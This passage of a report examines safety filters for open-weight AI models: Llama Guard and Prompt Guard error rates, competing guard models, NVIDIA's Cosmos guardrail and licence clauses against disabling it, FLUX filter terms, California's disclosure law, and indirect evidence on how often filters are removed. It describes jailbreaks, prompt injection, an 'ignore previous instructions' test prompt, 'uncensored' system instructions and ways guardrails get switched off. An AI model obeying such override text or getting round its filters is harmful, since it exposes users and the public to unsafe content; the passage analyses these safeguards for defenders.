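The table applies this to 10,000 English answers, with Meta's recall of 69% and false positive rate of 11%.

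| Unsafe answers among 10,000 | Unsafe answers flagged | Harmless answers flagged | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3,450 | 550 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 690 | 990 | 59% |
| 100 | 69 | 1,089 | 94% |
| 10 | 7 | 1,099 | 99% |

At these rates, almost 14% of all answers must be unsafe for at least half the flags to be correct. That is far more than one would expect from a homework helper or a customer service assistant. If 100 of 10,000 answers are unsafe, a reviewer would read 1,158 flagged answers to find 69 unsafe ones, and the filter would miss the other 31. If the program blocks flagged answers automatically, it refuses 1,089 harmless requests.

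Most services probably get fewer false flags than this. Meta drew its test items from the hazard categories, so its harmless examples presumably include many on sensitive subjects, and ordinary conversation about recipes or spreadsheets should cause fewer false alarms. But if the false-alarm rate on harmless answers were 1% instead of 11%, 10,000 answers that included 100 unsafe ones would still produce 99 false flags and 69 correct ones, so 59% of the flags would be false.

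### Prompt Guard

Prompt Guard, which Meta introduced in July 2024, checks for attacks on the model instead of harmful content. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* distinguishes two kinds. A jailbreak is an instruction that tries to override the model's safety training. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in third-party material, such as a web page that an assistant reads for the user. Neither has to involve anything in Llama Guard's categories, and a plain request for bomb instructions is harmful but contains no attack of either kind.

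Prompt Guard 2 comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. Llama Guard 4 is about 140 times the size of the larger one. Meta built both Prompt Guard models on DeBERTa, a family of small text classifiers from Microsoft. They output only a label, "benign" or "malicious", with a score, and they don't generate text or accept a policy. In Meta's examples, "Hello, world!" scores 0.001, and a prompt that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions scores 1.000. According to *Prompt Guard*, another page of Mozilla's documentation, the smaller model handles only English, and neither is meant to check a model's answers.

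Meta tested the models on a private collection of attacks, separate from the training data. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, it reported recall at the threshold where 1% of harmless prompts cause a false alarm. Fixing the false positive rate makes recall figures easier to compare than those for Llama Guard 4, where both numbers vary from row to row. But if one prompt in a hundred is an attack, a detector with perfect recall at this threshold would still raise 99 false alarms for every 100 correct ones.

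Longer documents are more likely to cause false alarms. Prompt Guard processes at most 512 tokens at once, and Meta recommends splitting longer text into segments and checking each. If each harmless segment independently has a 1% chance of causing a false alarm, a harmless document of 20 segments has an 18% chance of causing at least one (1 − 0.99^20). Errors on neighbouring segments are probably related, which would lower the figure, but a developer whose assistant reads long documents will probably still need a higher threshold for flagging text than one who checks short questions.

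Meta also publishes Code Shield, a filter for insecure code, and *LlamaFirewall* (2025), a framework of security checks for AI agents. Agents are systems that act on a user's behalf by running code or sending messages. Meta uses LlamaFirewall in its own products.

### Connecting a guard to a model

A program that checks both prompts and answers sends the user's prompt to the guard first. If the verdict is "safe", the program passes the prompt to the main model, then sends the prompt and the answer together to the guard. It shows the user the answer only if the second verdict is also "safe". The developer has to write all of these steps, including what happens after an "unsafe" verdict. The guard only returns a line or two of text, so a program that ignores the verdict will still show the answer.

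Developers can check only the prompt or only the answer. Checking the prompt catches unsafe requests before the main model runs. Checking only the answer gives the main model a chance to respond safely to an unsafe prompt, and the answer is blocked only if it is unsafe. In some of Meta's internal tests, checking prompts reduced safety violations more than checking answers did, but also led to more refusals.

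The guard exchanges only text with the rest of the program, so it works with any language model. NVIDIA, for example, built a derivative of Llama Guard into its Cosmos video models. In its original card for Llama 4 Scout, Meta lists Llama Guard, Prompt Guard and Code Shield among the system protections that developers "should deploy" with Llama 4, and recommends them for other language models too. Meta also states there that Llama 4 is not designed to run in isolation and that all of its reference demonstrations include the safeguards by default. The guards in those demonstrations are called by the code around the model, not by anything in Scout's weights, so a developer who writes a new program starts without them.

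On its *Llama Protections* page for developers, Meta recommends filtering everything that goes into or comes out of a language model, according to each developer's own content rules. Meta also says that no single guardrail can prevent all risks.

In Meta's safety tests of Llama 4 for common uses such as chatbots, Llama Guard 3 filtered both prompts and answers. The results therefore describe the combination, and a person who runs the weights alone has less protection than the tested system provided. Meta used the older guard although it had announced an updated one with Llama 4. The main models came out on 5 April 2025, and Llama Guard 4 reached Hugging Face on 29 April, according to NVIDIA's *Llama Guard 4 12B* (2025).

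François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, a report from a meeting of more than 45 AI experts and practitioners, note that most closed models offered through hosted services include some built-in safety mechanisms. Developers who use open models have to assemble their own from tools that often don't work together, which takes time and money. For example, Mozilla's any-guardrail library supports Llama Guard 3 but deliberately leaves out Llama Guard 4, because version 4 needs image-processing software that the library doesn't install. To download Llama Guard 4 from Hugging Face, developers also have to accept Meta's licence and submit their full legal name, date of birth and organisation.

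### Memory and delay

Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters, and Meta stores each in two bytes, so the weights take up about 24 GB. This is much smaller than Scout, but larger than many models that people run at home. Someone running OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model would need almost twice as much memory for the guard as for the model. Compressing its weights would save memory but might make the guard less accurate. For small devices, Meta still recommends a version of Llama Guard 3 that has 1 billion parameters and needs about 2 GB.

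Guard models add only a short delay on suitable hardware. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports a median time per check of about 21 milliseconds for the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, 63 for the 8-billion-parameter version and 86 for Llama Guard 4. *RealGuard* (2026) reports similar times for its own classifiers, at 29 milliseconds for 1 billion parameters and 68 for 8 billion. An optional step in *RealGuard* that converts the guard's internal reasoning into something a person can inspect adds another 218 to 245 milliseconds.

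The wait for an answer may bother users more than these figures suggest. Chat programs usually show an answer as the model writes it, but a program whose guard checks finished answers must hold the text back until the end. An answer that takes 20 seconds to generate then appears after 20 seconds instead of almost immediately, even though the check takes only a tenth of a second.

A developer without enough spare memory to run the guard can pay for a hosted copy. Together AI, which runs open models for customers, offers Llama Guard 4. But using a hosted guard sends every prompt and answer off the user's computer, which many people run models locally to avoid.

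### Other guard models in 2025 and 2026

Llama Guard has several competitors, most of them smaller. The table compares it with four of the main ones.

| Guard | Developer | Parameters (billions) | Licence | Can the user write the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | 12 | Llama 4 Community License | Partly: the categories are editable, but Meta trained the model on its own |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | 20 or 120 | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
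| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | 0.6, 4 or 8 | Apache 2.0 | No |
| ShieldGemma | Google | 2, 9 or 27 | Gemma terms of use | No |
| Granite Guardian | IBM | 2, 3, 5 or 8 | Apache 2.0 | Yes |

Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source licence with few conditions, whereas Meta's and Google's licences forbid certain uses.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard differs most from Llama Guard because it is a reasoning model, which works through the question in text before giving a verdict, and has no default policy. For this reason, *AprielGuard* (2025) used its own categories and instructions when it compared gpt-oss-safeguard with a new guard. Any published score for gpt-oss-safeguard therefore depends on the tester's policy as well as the model, and a deployer who writes a vague policy can expect worse results.

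Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for borderline content. Strict mode treats this content as unsafe, and loose mode treats it as safe. *YuFeng-XGuard* reports that the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard has an average score of 87.1 in loose mode and 78.9 in strict mode. Loose mode will score better on a benchmark that defines unsafe content narrowly, but strict mode might still suit a service for children.

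Guard models rank differently on different tests. *YuFeng-XGuard* gives the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma an average of 86.0, ahead of gpt-oss-safeguard at 84.7. In a comparison on answers alone, *HaloGuard 2.0* reports averages of 62.3 for ShieldGemma, using figures from Alibaba, and 80.9 for gpt-oss-safeguard. A single guard's scores also vary widely, with gpt-oss-safeguard ranging from 63.8 to 93.8 across six benchmarks in the same comparison. A lead of a few points is therefore weak evidence that one guard is better, especially in a paper written to introduce a new guard.

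A developer can also give a general language model a written policy and ask whether a text violates it. *BELLS-O* (2026) compares systems for supervising language models, including general models such as GPT-5.4 and gpt-oss-20b, dedicated guards, and commercial products. Someone who already runs gpt-oss-20b could use it to check its own answers without loading a second model. However, a prompt that tricks the model when it answers may well trick it again when it checks the answer.

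### What Meta shipped with Muse Glimmer

Meta released Muse Glimmer in August 2026 without a guard model. According to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026), it is Meta's first open-weight model since Llama 4, released 16 months earlier, and its first under Apache 2.0. Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, lists everything in the release: the full weights, two compressed versions, an image encoder and a small "drafter" model that speeds up text generation. The drafter is optional, as Llama Guard is for Llama 4.

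In the Muse Glimmer card, Meta still "strongly" advises developers to deploy the model as part of a larger system with additional protections, and to have a person confirm any irreversible action when the model acts as an agent. But the card names no specific protection tools, whereas the Llama 4 card named three. The Llama 4 card also said that Meta had tested its models together with Llama Guard 3. The new card refers only to Muse Glimmer and "those safeguards", which it does not identify, so outsiders cannot reproduce the system Meta tested.

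Meta instead trained the model on examples of safe behaviour and penalised violations of its policies. On Siren AgentDojo, a test of attacks on agents, 28.4% of attacks still succeeded against Muse Glimmer, compared with 25.6% for Google's Gemma 4 31B and 40.3% for Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B, two open-weight models of similar size.

Llama Guard works with any language model, so users can add it to Muse Glimmer. In August 2026, Meta's *Llama 4* page still listed its protection tools in a general safety menu as "Llama Protections". But Meta designed Muse Glimmer for personal computers, and the smaller compressed version needs about 20 GB of a 24 GB graphics card once the image encoder and drafter are loaded. An uncompressed Llama Guard 4 would need a second card of that size. The 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 would fit in the remaining 4 GB, but it checks only text and would miss harmful content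 in the images that Muse Glimmer accepts.

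## Filters built into the software and required by licence

Meta recommends Llama Guard but leaves developers to connect it. Some other companies build the filter into the pipeline so that it runs by default, as Hugging Face did with the Stable Diffusion safety checker. Some make the filter a condition of the licence, so that a user who removes it loses the right to use the model. NVIDIA did both when it released its Cosmos video models in January 2025.

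NVIDIA's Cosmos models generate short videos from text, pictures or other videos. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes them as a step towards general-purpose simulators of the physical world, for people who build robots and self-driving cars. A car developer, for example, could generate street scenes in rain and fog instead of filming them. Few such users want anything that a safety filter would block.

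### The four parts of the Cosmos guardrail

NVIDIA (2025) describes a safeguard module, Cosmos Guardrail, with four components. A keyword list and a guard model check text before the video model runs, and a frame classifier and a face-blurring filter process the frames the video model produces.

NVIDIA's staff chose the keywords by hand to catch unusual cases. The guardrail reduces each word to its dictionary form and then searches for whole words, according to a description quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). If "shoot" were on the list, the search would also catch "shoots" and "shot", but not "offshoot". It would also block "a film crew shoots an advert", because a keyword search ignores context.

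The guard model, Aegis, can take context into account. NVIDIA made it by fine-tuning the first Llama Guard on its own dataset, which covers 13 categories of risk. In NVIDIA's examples, the guardrail allows the prompt "A dog is playing with a ball" and blocks "A man wearing only socks". The guard model presumably blocked the second prompt, since none of its words is likely to be on a keyword list.

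According to *Cosmos Guardrail*, a page of NVIDIA's early documentation, both text checks run twice, first on the user's prompt and then on the "upsampled" prompt, a longer description that another model writes from it. The second run can catch anything unsafe that the rewriting added. NVIDIA lists only text as input for this stage, although some Cosmos models also accept a starting picture. If a user supplies an unsafe picture with a harmless prompt, the guardrail cannot catch it until the video is finished.

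The frame classifier sorts video frames into safe and unsafe categories. Like the Stable Diffusion safety checker, it works from image embeddings, which come from an encoder called SigLIP, but it judges them with a small network that NVIDIA trained instead of a fixed list of concepts. The trained classifier in the earlier audit of image filters flagged women far more often than men. NVIDIA's classifier may not share that fault, but NVIDIA gives no error rates on the guardrail's page and answers "None" to a question about measures against unwanted bias.

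Checking a video frame by frame can also cause more false alarms, as checking a long document in segments does with Prompt Guard. The first Cosmos text-to-video model produces 121 frames per video. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless frame in a thousand, and a single flagged frame blocked the video, the filter would block up to 11% of harmless videos (1 − 0.999^121).

The last component changes the video instead of blocking it. It pixelates every face it detects that is larger than 20 by 20 pixels. A square of that size fills about 0.04% of a Cosmos frame, so the filter pixelates even fairly distant pedestrians. This protects the privacy of anyone whose likeness appears in a video. It also removes details that a car developer might need, such as whether a pedestrian is looking towards the car, so some users have an innocent reason to want the filter off.

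### About 17 gigabytes of graphics memory

NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Predict1*, the documentation for the first video models, lists their peak memory use on a graphics card. Users can reduce it by offloading parts of the pipeline, which means moving them off the card when they aren't in use. An offloaded guardrail still checks every prompt and video, but the program must reload it each time. The difference between the peaks with and without the guardrail on the card is an estimate of the guardrail's memory use. In the table, 7B and 14B stand for 7 and 14 billion parameters.

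| Model | Guardrail on the card | Guardrail offloaded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, text to video | 74.0 GB | 57.1 GB | 16.9 GB |
| 7B, picture or video to video | 76.5 GB | 59.9 GB | 16.6 GB |
| 14B, text to video | More than 80 GB | 70.5 GB | More than 9.5 GB |
| 14B, picture or video to video | More than 80 GB | 73.3 GB | More than 6.7 GB |

(The prompt upsampler is offloaded in every case.)

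For the smaller text-to-video model, the guardrail accounts for 23% of peak memory use. Aegis probably takes up most of this, since its 7 billion parameters need 14 GB at two bytes each.

The guardrail's memory use matters more for the larger models, which don't fit on an 80 GB graphics card while it is loaded. NVIDIA offloaded the guardrail when it timed them. The smaller text-to-video model took about 380 seconds to make a five-second clip on a data-centre graphics card, so a brief check of the prompt would hardly be noticeable. The main drawback for the user is the memory the guardrail takes up, and offloading frees that memory while keeping the filter.

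### A guardrail that "cannot be disabled"

NVIDIA wrote in the early documentation that the guardrail is integrated into the Cosmos pipelines and "cannot be disabled". This can only have meant that the software had no setting for turning it off, since users can edit the code on their own computers.

NVIDIA added such a setting to a later model, Cosmos-Predict2. Its *Model Reference* lists a switch that turns off the prompt checks, which are on by default. One of NVIDIA's own examples, which uses eight graphics cards to generate a long video of a forklift in a warehouse, turns them off. NVIDIA doesn't explain why, and the prompt contains nothing that a filter should block. People often start from a working example and change only the prompt, and anyone who does so here has no prompt filter and may not notice.

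Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* also lists the guardrail, or safety checker, as a separate, optional component of a Cosmos pipeline, next to the text encoder and the generator.

Because the filter is on by default, someone who installs Cosmos and types a prompt gets it even if they don't know it exists.

### NVIDIA's licence texts compared

The June 2024 version of NVIDIA's Open Model License did not mention guardrails. Users lost their rights under it if they sued someone for copyright or patent infringement over the model. In the January 2025 version, released with Cosmos, NVIDIA added that a user's rights end automatically if the user acts to "bypass, disable, reduce the efficacy of, or circumvent" a safety guardrail in the model. The version dated 28 April 2025 has the same clause (NVIDIA, 2025).

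The 24 October version of the licence (NVIDIA, 2025) has an exception that lets users remove a guardrail if they have "a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case". The exception may be slightly older than October, because there was at least one version in between, dated 23 September, which NVIDIA attached to *Cosmos Predict2.5 2B* (2025).

In March 2026, NVIDIA issued a separate document, the NVIDIA Open Model Agreement. It has no guardrail clause, and NVIDIA does not describe it in the text as a replacement for the Open Model License.

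| Document | Date | If a user removes a guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Open Model License | 14 June 2024 | No provision |
| NVIDIA Open Model License | 6 January 2025 | Rights end automatically |
| NVIDIA Open Model License | 28 April 2025 | Rights end automatically |
| NVIDIA Open Model License | 24 October 2025 | Rights end automatically, unless a substantially similar guardrail is in place |
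| NVIDIA Open Model Agreement | 9 March 2026 | No provision |

The January clause covers deleting the filter, but it also applies to a guardrail's "hyperparameter", which would include the threshold at which a classifier counts a frame as unsafe. Raising that threshold to get fewer false alarms would reduce the guardrail's efficacy. Taking a keyword off the list because it blocks innocent prompts could also breach the clause.

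Under that wording, deployers who replaced the guardrail with a stricter one lost their rights, because they had still disabled the original. The October exception fixes this. Researchers who switch the filter off to see what the model produces without it still lose their rights, because neither version has an exception for research. NVIDIA offers custom licences, so a research group could ask for permission.

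In the October wording, NVIDIA also does not define "substantially similar" or name who decides. A car developer who removes the face blurring but keeps the videos on a private server could argue that access controls protect privacy just as well. NVIDIA could reply that access controls aren't similar to blurring. Courts in Santa Clara County, California, would have to settle the dispute under Delaware law.

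The clause also applies only to the person who removes the filter. If someone publishes a copy of a Cosmos model with the filter already removed, people who download it have not disabled anything themselves, so they may well not be in breach, although the publisher is.

According to NVIDIA (2025), Cosmos-Predict2, the model with the switch, came with a licence version dated 30 April 2025. If that version kept the wording of two days earlier, anyone who ran NVIDIA's forklift example exactly as written would, on a literal reading, lose the right to use the model. A court would probably find that NVIDIA permitted use of the switch by supplying and documenting it, but a company lawyer reading only the licence might conclude the opposite.

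### Cosmos 3 keeps the filter and drops the clause

Cosmos 3, the current family, came out on 31 May 2026 under a different licence, OpenMDW-1.1. Three days earlier, the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit organisation that supports open-source software, had published it and announced that NVIDIA would use it for future Cosmos releases. The licence has no guardrail clause and allows users to deal in the model "without restriction". They have to pass on the licence and its notices with any copy, and they lose their rights if they start a patent or copyright lawsuit over the model.

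The Linux Foundation argues that standard permissive terms make open models easier to adopt than custom licences with usage limits. A clause that penalised users for modifying a guardrail would also be hard to reconcile with the accepted definition of open source, which requires licences to permit modifications and not to discriminate between fields of use. In *For Approval*, Dolan (2026) submitted OpenMDW-1.1 to the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition, and affirmed that the licence meets both requirements. He lists 19 NVIDIA models under OpenMDW-1.1, some of them outside the Cosmos family.

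Cosmos 3 still includes the filter, which NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), last updated in August, describes as "enabled by default". It runs the same four kinds of check as before, but now uses Alibaba's Qwen3Guard as the text classifier.

The model card for NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) is not entirely clear about its guardrail. The video examples turn the guardrail on explicitly, and the card makes users responsible for implementing guardrails before deployment. NVIDIA also warns that generated videos "will not blur" people in the input, although the default guardrail includes face blurring. The warning may refer to the model's output before filtering. Deployers who need faces blurred should test whether the guardrail does this.

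Cosmos 3 and its guardrail have separate licences. NVIDIA's download page for the guardrail, which describes the version with Aegis, lists the Open Model License of January 2025, and the guardrail is itself a "Model" under that licence. If those terms still apply, someone who removes the guardrail from Cosmos 3 loses at most the right to use the guardrail. They keep the right to use Cosmos 3, which comes from OpenMDW-1.1.

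NVIDIA filtered Cosmos 3's training data for sexual content, graphic violence, weapons instructions and other harmful material, a safeguard that users can't leave out. It acknowledges that no filtering on this scale can guarantee complete removal. People who downloaded the older Cosmos models are still bound by the licences that came with them.

### FLUX: a filter or a human reviewer

The card for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, an image generator with 12 billion parameters, lists safeguards in the training data, weights, pipeline and licence. The company's code repository includes filters for illegal or infringing content. The non-commercial licence requires users to apply filters or review the images manually, but it does not require them to keep a particular filter.

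But people can run the model without the company's code. The card also recommends Hugging Face's Diffusers library, and its example for that library doesn't call a filter. As with Llama 4's starter instructions, anyone who follows the example gets a model with no separate filter, but this licence still requires them to filter or review.

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-klein-9B / LICENSE.md* requires users of this newer model to filter its output or have someone review the images before distributing them, publicly or otherwise. The filter can be the company's own or any other that prevents unlawful or infringing content. A hobbyist who never shares a picture arguably has nothing to review and can comply without running a filter.

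The filters can be stricter than the licence. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 dev*, that model's repository has filters that check prompts and images for sexual or otherwise offensive content and for infringement of intellectual property. Many sexual images are legal, so a user can replace the company's filters with one that blocks only unlawful and infringing images and still meet a duty worded like the one in the klein licence.

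Black Forest Labs can enforce some filters on its hosted service without customers' cooperation. The company says that filters from another firm, Hive, check for child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent (description reproduced in NVIDIA, 2025, a page on the image-editing model FLUX.1 Kontext). Developers who use the service cannot adjust or remove these filters, although they can adjust others, such as the one for gore.

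| | FLUX.1 Kontext [pro], hosted service | FLUX.1 Kontext [dev], downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the filters | Black Forest Labs | The user |
| Child abuse and non-consensual images | The customer can't change the filters | The user can remove the filters, but must filter or review under the licence |
| Gore | The customer can adjust the filter | The user decides, within the law and the licence |
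| How the company can check | On its own servers | By asking known deployers |

The company also trained both models to be less likely to produce such images, so some of the protection is in the weights. Outside testers tried to obtain abusive images from 21 intermediate versions of the two models, and the company reports "very high resilience" in the final versions. It also reports that its open-weight model was more resilient than similar open-weight models, but it gives no figures on that page.

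Businesses that run the weights commercially accept stricter terms. Under Black Forest Labs' *Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2025), they agree to use filtering or review, to report data such as the number of images they generate, and to delete the model when the licence ends. The company can also require them to use tracking software, or filters that it provides or endorses, but it makes them acknowledge that it has "no control" over their filtering. It can use the image count to work out what a customer owes, but not to check whether any of the images were filtered.

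### Enforcing a condition without seeing the use

To enforce a filter clause, a developer has to find out that someone removed the filter, identify that person and have a sanction that matters to them. All three are difficult with a private user. The software does not report the removal, a name on a download form does not show what happened to the files afterwards, and the files keep working after the licence ends. Automatic termination, as in NVIDIA's clause, removes the need to send a notice but does not help NVIDIA detect the removal.

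A developer can enforce its licence much more easily against a business that sells a product built on the model. The product is public, so the developer can send it test prompts and check the output. The business also has a reputation, customers who ask about compliance, and money that a court can award. Black Forest Labs says it may approach "known deployers" at random to verify that they have filters or manual review in place. Its model cards do not give a number of checks or any results.

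The company also reserves the right to ban developers who intentionally and repeatedly break its rules. The Kontext description applies this to violations through the hosted service, where a ban takes effect immediately because the company controls access.

Neither NVIDIA nor Black Forest Labs mentions, in its model cards or licence texts, ending anyone's licence for removing a filter. This is weak evidence about enforcement, because companies have little reason to publicise such disputes and many would be settled privately, but it does mean that outsiders can't judge how much the clauses deter users from removing filters.

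A licence can still be useful without lawsuits. Many businesses follow licence terms even when nobody checks, because their lawyers or insurers insist. The terms also determine who pays when something goes wrong. Black Forest Labs' commercial customers agree to defend the company against claims over their images, including claims that arise because they had no filter, which gives them a financial reason to keep one. An anonymous person making abusive images at home faces no such pressure, and already risks criminal penalties far more serious than losing a licence.

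### California's rule on removed disclosures

California has put a licence condition of this kind into law, though for labels instead of safety filters. Its AI Transparency Act (Senate Bill 942), passed in 2024, applies to companies whose generative AI systems are publicly accessible in California and have more than a million monthly users. They must place a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems create, so that others can detect where the content came from. The step that inserts the disclosure can be a separate part of the pipeline, like a safety checker, and a user with the code can leave it out.

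A company that licenses its system to others must require them by contract to keep the system able to insert the disclosure. If the company learns that a licensee has modified the system so that it can no longer do this, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. A company that breaks the Act faces a penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If a licensee keeps using the system after losing the licence, public lawyers can seek a court order and their legal costs.

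The Act requires a company to enforce the condition only once it knows about the removal. It does not require companies to look for removals, so a developer of open-weight models that never hears from its users would rarely have to revoke a licence.

A 2025 amendment, Assembly Bill 853, postponed the Act's start from January to August 2026 and extended it to websites that offer AI systems for download. From January 2027, these sites may not knowingly offer a system that fails to insert the required disclosures. A site that hosts models can inspect what people upload, which a developer cannot do with copies on private computers. The rule could therefore limit the spread of modified versions on sites that comply, but it does not affect copies that people already have.

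## How often the modules are removed or left out

No study appears to measure how many people run an open-weight model without its safeguard module. Researchers have scanned the internet for AI servers, counted modified models on download sites and searched public code, but to measure other things, so any claim about how common removal is rests on indirect evidence.

Developers can't see what users ask models running on the users' own computers, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a 2026 NPR story carried by WXXI News. Measuring how often users remove the filters would require a survey or software that reports which parts of a pipeline are running. People who run models at home for privacy are unlikely to welcome such software.

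The result would also depend on what the researcher counted. Suppose 1,000 people run image generators at home, 100 using a model whose pipeline includes a checker and 900 using a model that comes without one. If 20 of the 100 switched the checker off, the removal rate is 20%, but 920 people, or 92%, have no checker. Quoting the second figure as a removal rate would overstate it more than fourfold.

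### Scans of public servers

Some people run AI models on machines that anyone can reach over the internet, often by accident. Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, used a search engine for internet-connected devices and found 320,102 publicly reachable services across 15 programs in April 2025. They also collected 158 functions that the programs' documentation describes for use by other software, and five of these are moderation checks.

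At least ten of the 15 programs have no separate moderation function in their documentation, because five functions can belong to at most five programs. But a filter can work without a separate function, as the Stable Diffusion safety checker does inside its pipeline. So the count describes what the programs offer and can't show which servers have a filter running.

Among the services were 15,219 copies of ComfyUI, a program in which users build image pipelines on screen by connecting the parts. Whether such a pipeline contains a checker depends on the person who assembled it. Testing a random sample would give the share that do, and the sample could be small. For a margin of error e, the standard formula is:

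n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

Here 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, and p is the share being estimated, which researchers set to 0.5 when they know nothing about it. A margin of 5 percentage points requires 385 servers, or about 375 after a correction for the limited number of ComfyUI services. Hou and colleagues sampled to this standard when they tested services for insecure settings. The obstacle to testing filters is ethical and legal, because researchers would have to send strangers' computers requests for pictures that the filters should block.

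*Silent Brothers*, a study by a security company's research group, SentinelLABS, came closer to counting removed safeguards. SentinelLABS scanned for 293 days with Censys, a firm that maps the internet, and found 175,108 machines running Ollama, a popular program for language models. Of these, 201, or about one in 870, gave their models standard "uncensored" instructions to drop their safety behaviour. SentinelLABS treats 201 as a lower bound because it could see only the instructions that the machines revealed. These instructions target the model's refusal training, not a separate filter, and a machine without them may still have no filter.

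Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned for the same program every day for a year, until February 2026, and recorded which models each machine had installed. This method could count the machines that have a guard model such as Llama Guard, but none of the study's four research questions concerns filters. That count would also be hard to interpret, because an application may never call an installed guard, or may call one on another machine.

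Public servers are also a poor sample of users. Ollama installed directly on a computer accepts requests only from that computer unless the user changes a setting, so scans miss users who keep the default. Addresses don't correspond one-to-one with users, either. Xu and colleagues found 152,137 addresses over the year but only about 13,000 on an average day, and 26% of the addresses appeared on only one day.

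### Programs and hosts that omit the filter

The evidence about defaults is better, because anyone can read the instructions that come with a model. People who follow the starter instructions for Stable Diffusion 2 or XL, Llama 4, or FLUX.1 Krea in Hugging Face's library get no separate filter, but the original Stable Diffusion pipeline and NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 run one by default.

Ollama belongs with the first group. Xu and colleagues describe its functions as running models, computing embeddings, and downloading, creating, copying and deleting models, and none of these functions is a safety filter.

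These defaults don't show what share of users run a model without a filter. That would require knowing how many people use each program and how many of them change the default, and neither number seems to be available. Most people probably keep the default, and if so, far more people lack a filter because none came with the model than because they removed one.

Replicate, which runs open models for customers, turns on a safety checker when people use Stable Diffusion XL, the Flux base model or any model derived from either through its website. Programmers who send requests from their own software can turn it off, according to Replicate's *Safety checking*. The company says it allows this because the checker sometimes flags safe pictures and the programmer may prefer a different filter.

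Since the standard Stable Diffusion XL pipeline has no checker, Replicate presumably added one. Visitors to Replicate's website therefore use the model with a filter, and some programmers who turn the checker off run another filter in its place. Counting either group as unfiltered would be wrong. Unlike the developer of a downloaded model, Replicate could count how often programmers turn the checker off, but its page on safety checking gives no figure.

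### Why download counts mislead

Comparing a filter's downloads with those of its model may not give a reliable estimate of how often users remove the filter. NVIDIA's page for the first Cosmos guardrail showed 638 downloads in one month of 2025, but even a much higher count for the video models would not necessarily mean that most users went without the guardrail.

But the first four Cosmos video models, discussed earlier, all use the same guardrail, so someone who tries all four downloads four models and one guardrail. That ratio would suggest that 75% of use is unfiltered, even if the guardrail checked every video. A company may also download a file once and copy it to 50 machines, while a test server that downloads its files again each morning adds about 30 downloads a month without adding a user.

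The Stable Diffusion version 1 pipeline on Hugging Face includes its own copy of the safety checker, so download counts for CompVis' separate checker page leave out people who got the checker with the pipeline. Download counts for the pipeline include people who then switch the checker off.

Other people download a filter for purposes other than guarding a model. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of how training data affects unsafe image generation, researchers ran the Stable Diffusion checker and Llama Guard 3 over 7.94 million training images. The Stable Diffusion checker flagged 2.43% of them, about 193,000, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 12.76%, about a million. Each filter's almost eight million checks may have come from one download, and none of them screened content passing between a generator and a user.

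*GenAI Arena* (2024) describes a similar case, a platform where the public compares the work of image and video generators and votes for the better one. Its operators voluntarily applied Llama Guard to the prompts before publishing the voting data, to protect people who would use the dataset. We can't tell from this whether a filter checked the pictures that visitors saw.

### Image models made for prohibited content

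People who publish a model leave more evidence than people who only run one. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight model-sharing sites for image generators advertised for uses that the major sites prohibit or restrict. They found 23,947 such models, 76% of which offered sexual or nude images. The most popular model had more than 19 million downloads.

The researchers searched with 99 keywords, including "NSFW", so they found only models whose publishers advertised the purpose. The results don't show what share of all image models serves such uses. The researchers also counted each version of a model, and each copy on another site, separately. About 41% of the models had copies on more than one site.

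The study didn't measure how many people remove a filter. A model made for sexual pictures would be of little use with the Stable Diffusion safety checker on, so most people who use such a model presumably have no checker running, or one that misses a great deal. They didn't necessarily remove a checker, since at least one of the 12 models with more than a million downloads is based on Stable Diffusion XL, which comes without one on Hugging Face.

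*Video Deepfake Abuse* reports figures that support the same conclusion. Searches for three words associated with nudity returned at least 179,345 results for Stable Diffusion 1 models, 300,000 for Stable Diffusion XL and 128 for Stable Diffusion 2. Only version 1 came with the checker, yet it had far more results than version 2, so the counts follow the filtering of version 2's training data much more closely than the presence of the checker. People may also have avoided version 2 for other reasons, and the counts don't measure how many people used the models or how many images they made.

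Wang and colleagues found 1,102 code projects on GitHub that include these models, and two companies that offer 3,930 of them as hosted services. In both cases, someone other than the person typing the prompt has usually decided whether a filter runs.

Public code can also show a removal directly. If a programmer copies a face-swapping program that checks pictures for nudity, deletes the check and publishes the result, anyone can read the change. Each such copy proves one removal by one programmer, but counting the copies would not show how many people use them. Many of those users may never have seen the original program or known that it had a check.

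Investigators of child sexual abuse material approach the problem by starting with the images. Casper and colleagues, citing the Internet Watch Foundation (a British charity that works to remove such material from the internet) and others, write that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic abuse images. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report the same finding in a November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report*. This isn't independent confirmation, because Casper and Bengio contributed to both works.

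The finding concerns the tools used by offenders, who are a tiny and unusual part of the people who run image models. "Modified" here also refers to the models. An offender may have switched off a checker, chosen a model that never had one or used someone else's program, and the finding does not separate these cases. Investigators usually have only the finished picture, which contains no record of a filter that did not run.

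### Uncensored language models

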